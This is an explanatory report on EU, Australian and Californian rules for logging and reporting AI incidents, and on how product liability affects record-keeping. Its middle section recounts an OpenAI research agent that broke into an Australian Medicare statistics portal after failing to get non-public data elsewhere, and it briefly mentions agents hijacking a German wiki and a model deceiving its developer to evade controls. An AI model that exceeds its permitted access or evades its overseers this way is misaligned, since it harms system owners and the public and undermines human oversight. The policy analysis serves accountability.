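EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that put the EU's new product liability directive into effect. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's tracker last updated on 17 August 2026, lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws. Eight other countries, including Germany, had published bills. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new rules will apply from 9 December.

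The laws differ in ways that affect records. Denmark's bill lets courts order a company to create new documents from existing information, which could include a timeline assembled from scattered logs. Under Finland's, courts can order only existing evidence and can't enforce disclosure with fines. Finland also rejects the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, while most of the others keep it. Business leaders and lawyers warned at a meeting in Brussels in March that such differences could fragment the single market, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

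### What the AI Act requires companies to log

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs whether or not anyone sues. Its main logging duties cover high-risk AI systems:

| Article | Duty |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The organisation using the system keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, and tells the provider and the authorities about serious incidents |
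| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a death within ten days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A quick repair can destroy the only copy of the configuration that failed.

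According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, as Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS confirms. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the other three articles, but it covers the same systems, so it should have little practical effect before those dates.

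An ordinary coding assistant usually falls outside these articles because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and writing software isn't on its list of high-risk uses. If a company used an assistant to build a high-risk system, that system would need logs, but Article 12 covers how the finished system runs. A hiring system's log might record which applicants it rejected and when, but not which model wrote the code that ranked them.

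The provider of the model behind a coding assistant may still have a reporting duty. Under separate rules in the Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A customer who sends such a provider a well-documented failure may therefore be giving it evidence that it has to pass on.

### Other reporting duties

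The EU's Cyber Resilience Act reaches far more software. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as announced in the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). They apply to manufacturers of products with digital elements, from baby monitors to apps, when an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in a product or a severe incident affects its security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines:

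1. An early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem.
2. A full notification within 72 hours.
3. A final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

These deadlines apply whoever wrote the code. The company doesn't need to identify the model in the first 24 hours, and it would miss the deadline if it waited for replays before sending its warning. The records are more useful for the final report. If an agent introduced the vulnerability, a recall search can show whether the same model version introduced it in the company's other products, each of which might need its own report.

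California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the law's narrow definition, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls can count without injury if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a government website but injures nobody would probably not qualify.

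### The Medicare portal breach

An OpenAI agent did this in Australia in June 2026. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from a health statistics institute, failed, and turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament:

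| Date, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check of its public inbox | 84 |
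| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other national bodies have been told | 92 |

OpenAI's email described a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy effects minor.

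Only OpenAI could trace the breach to a model. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The portal's own logs might have recorded strange requests, but there was no reason for them to include a model ID. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. That review depended on old logs, and if OpenAI had deleted them after 30 days, it might never have discovered what the agent had done.

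Faster attribution and notice would have shortened the period in which somebody else could have used the same hole, but wouldn't have prevented the breach, which was over in about an hour. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the email forward to 15 August, 26 days earlier. The other 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and a deadline that starts with discovery can't shorten them. To shorten them, OpenAI would have needed to check its agents' outgoing requests as they happened. If it had noticed the breach within a day and sent notice within another three, the email would have gone out by 23 June, 79 days earlier than it did.

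The contents of OpenAI's notice and the inbox it went to also mattered. Services Australia first needed to know which server was vulnerable and how the agent had got in, and a model version would have been little help with that. The version is useful for finding other systems that the same model might have reached. The Guardian reported that the agent had accessed three other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). OpenAI sent the notice to an inbox for tips from the public, so it sat unread for almost 36 hours.

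OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of the first disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents by fixed deadlines.

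The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November and plans to introduce a bill in 2027. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. One recommendation is to consider making it an offence for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. Such an offence would make records of the developer's precautions important evidence for both the prosecution and the defence.

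### Whether liability discourages record-keeping

A company that logs everything may be creating evidence that can be used against it in court. For example, a session log could show that an agent warned about duplicate file names and that a developer approved the feature four seconds later. A competitor that kept no logs might tell the court that it can't say what happened. A lawyer concerned only with the next lawsuit could therefore reasonably advise the company to keep fewer records.

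A rough calculation shows which companies this would tempt. Let D be the damages, c the chance that a full log shows the company to be at fault, and u the chance that the company loses without a log. Then

expected cost with a log = c × D
expected cost without a log = u × D

Keeping the log is cheaper when c is lower than u. If u is 30%, logging benefits a careful company with a c of 10% but hurts a careless one with a c of 60%. Liability therefore discourages logging by the companies with the most to hide. A rule that raised u to 70% would make logging cheaper for the careless company too. This calculation omits other reasons to keep a log, such as fixing the fault and recovering money from a supplier.

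#### Presumptions against missing evidence

The EU directive's presumptions raise u. An article from the legal publisher Chambers calls the presumption against companies that refuse to disclose evidence a powerful incentive to cooperate. The presumption works well against a company that hides a log it has. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the presumption may not help against a company that never made a log, or that deleted it on a normal schedule before anyone complained.

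The presumption for excessive technical difficulty partly fills this gap. A claimant who shows that a defect is likely may be able to rely on the presumption, and the company would then have nothing to rebut it with. How often that happens will depend on how judges interpret "excessive".

US federal courts have a similar gap. A judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party should have kept them for a lawsuit and destroyed them to deprive the other side of them. Courts can also stop deletion once a case has begun. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Neither power can recover a log that nobody kept. Rules that require logging in advance, like Article 12, work better, but they don't cover most coding work.

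#### Legal privilege

Legal privilege keeps confidential communications between lawyers and clients out of court when their purpose is legal advice. It can protect a lawyer's memo on whether the shop is liable for the double refunds, but it wouldn't protect the log of session `5be7a4`, which the harness recorded in the ordinary course of work. Sending a log to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged.

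It is less certain whether companies must hand over investigation reports. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank hadn't shown that the report would have been different without the prospect of a lawsuit. Companies can respond by routing investigations through lawyers and limiting who sees the results. That may protect them in court, but it keeps the findings from engineers who could prevent the next failure. It would be better to let engineers write a factual account that they expect outsiders to read, and leave questions of legal fault to a separate memo.

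#### Protected reporting

Protected reporting lets a company tell an official body about an incident without giving opponents an admission to use against it. The Australian review recommends exploring protections for AI developers modelled on the country's "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company shares about a cyber incident. The legislation that created Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board (Australian Government, 2024) also has sections on legal privilege and on whether information given to the board is admissible as evidence.

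Such a rule should protect the report but leave the underlying logs open to disclosure in court. Otherwise a company could keep damaging evidence from a victim by reporting it first. Ezell and colleagues recommend separating a short incident report from the retained evidence, which would suit this arrangement.

Protection alone may not be enough. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI did not confirm that a group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until after Reuters had reported the incident. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. In that case and in the Medicare breach, OpenAI had the information and outsiders got it late. Both cases are evidence of reluctance to disclose incidents rather than reluctance to record them, and a mandatory deadline addresses that problem more directly than protection does.

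### Blaming the approver or sharing liability

The simplest rule would hold whoever approved a change accountable for it. Everyone would know whom to ask, nobody could blame the model, and developers would have a reason to read agent-written code before approving it.

But a developer can be held responsible only for what a careful reviewer could have found. When Koster approved the shorter timeout, the screen showed one line of a settings file and nothing about the retry code. Koster also didn't choose the model's training or the shop's retention period, and couldn't pay for a large loss. If the company can shift liability for every failure to its reviewers, it has less reason to give them time to read. The rule could also make the records less informative, because reviewers who fear personal liability may write as little as possible in their approvals.

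Under the EU directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can then try to recover money from the others. This suits failures with joint causes, because the user with the lost photos doesn't have to work out each company's part. A seller can't reduce what it owes the user by pointing to somebody else's mistake, and it can't exclude its liability in the terms of use.

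The companies then need to know the model version to divide the bill. Suppose the photo app uses one of two models from different providers to decide what to delete, and the seller has paid its users €90,000. Without a record of which model served the requests, the seller can't show which provider to claim from. With that record, it can replay the task and argue that the model was defective. Replays won't determine what percentage the provider owes, so a court or a contract has to set the shares.

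A seller may also be unable to share liability with a small supplier, because the directive lets sellers waive their right to recover from small software companies. Germany's and Slovakia's bills leave this option out, in Germany's case because it thinks ordinary contract law already allows such waivers. A start-up that makes a harness might insist on a waiver, and the seller would then pay for the harness's defects as well as its own.

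Sharing liability among companies is the better rule for compensating outsiders. The approver can have the narrower responsibility of checking what the review screen lets them check and refusing changes that it doesn't explain well enough. The company should keep a copy of that screen with the approval, so that a careful approver can defend their decision and a careless one can be identified. The company's contracts with its suppliers should also state how long the suppliers keep request logs and whether the company can obtain them for a lawsuit, since a claim may arrive years after a supplier would normally delete them.
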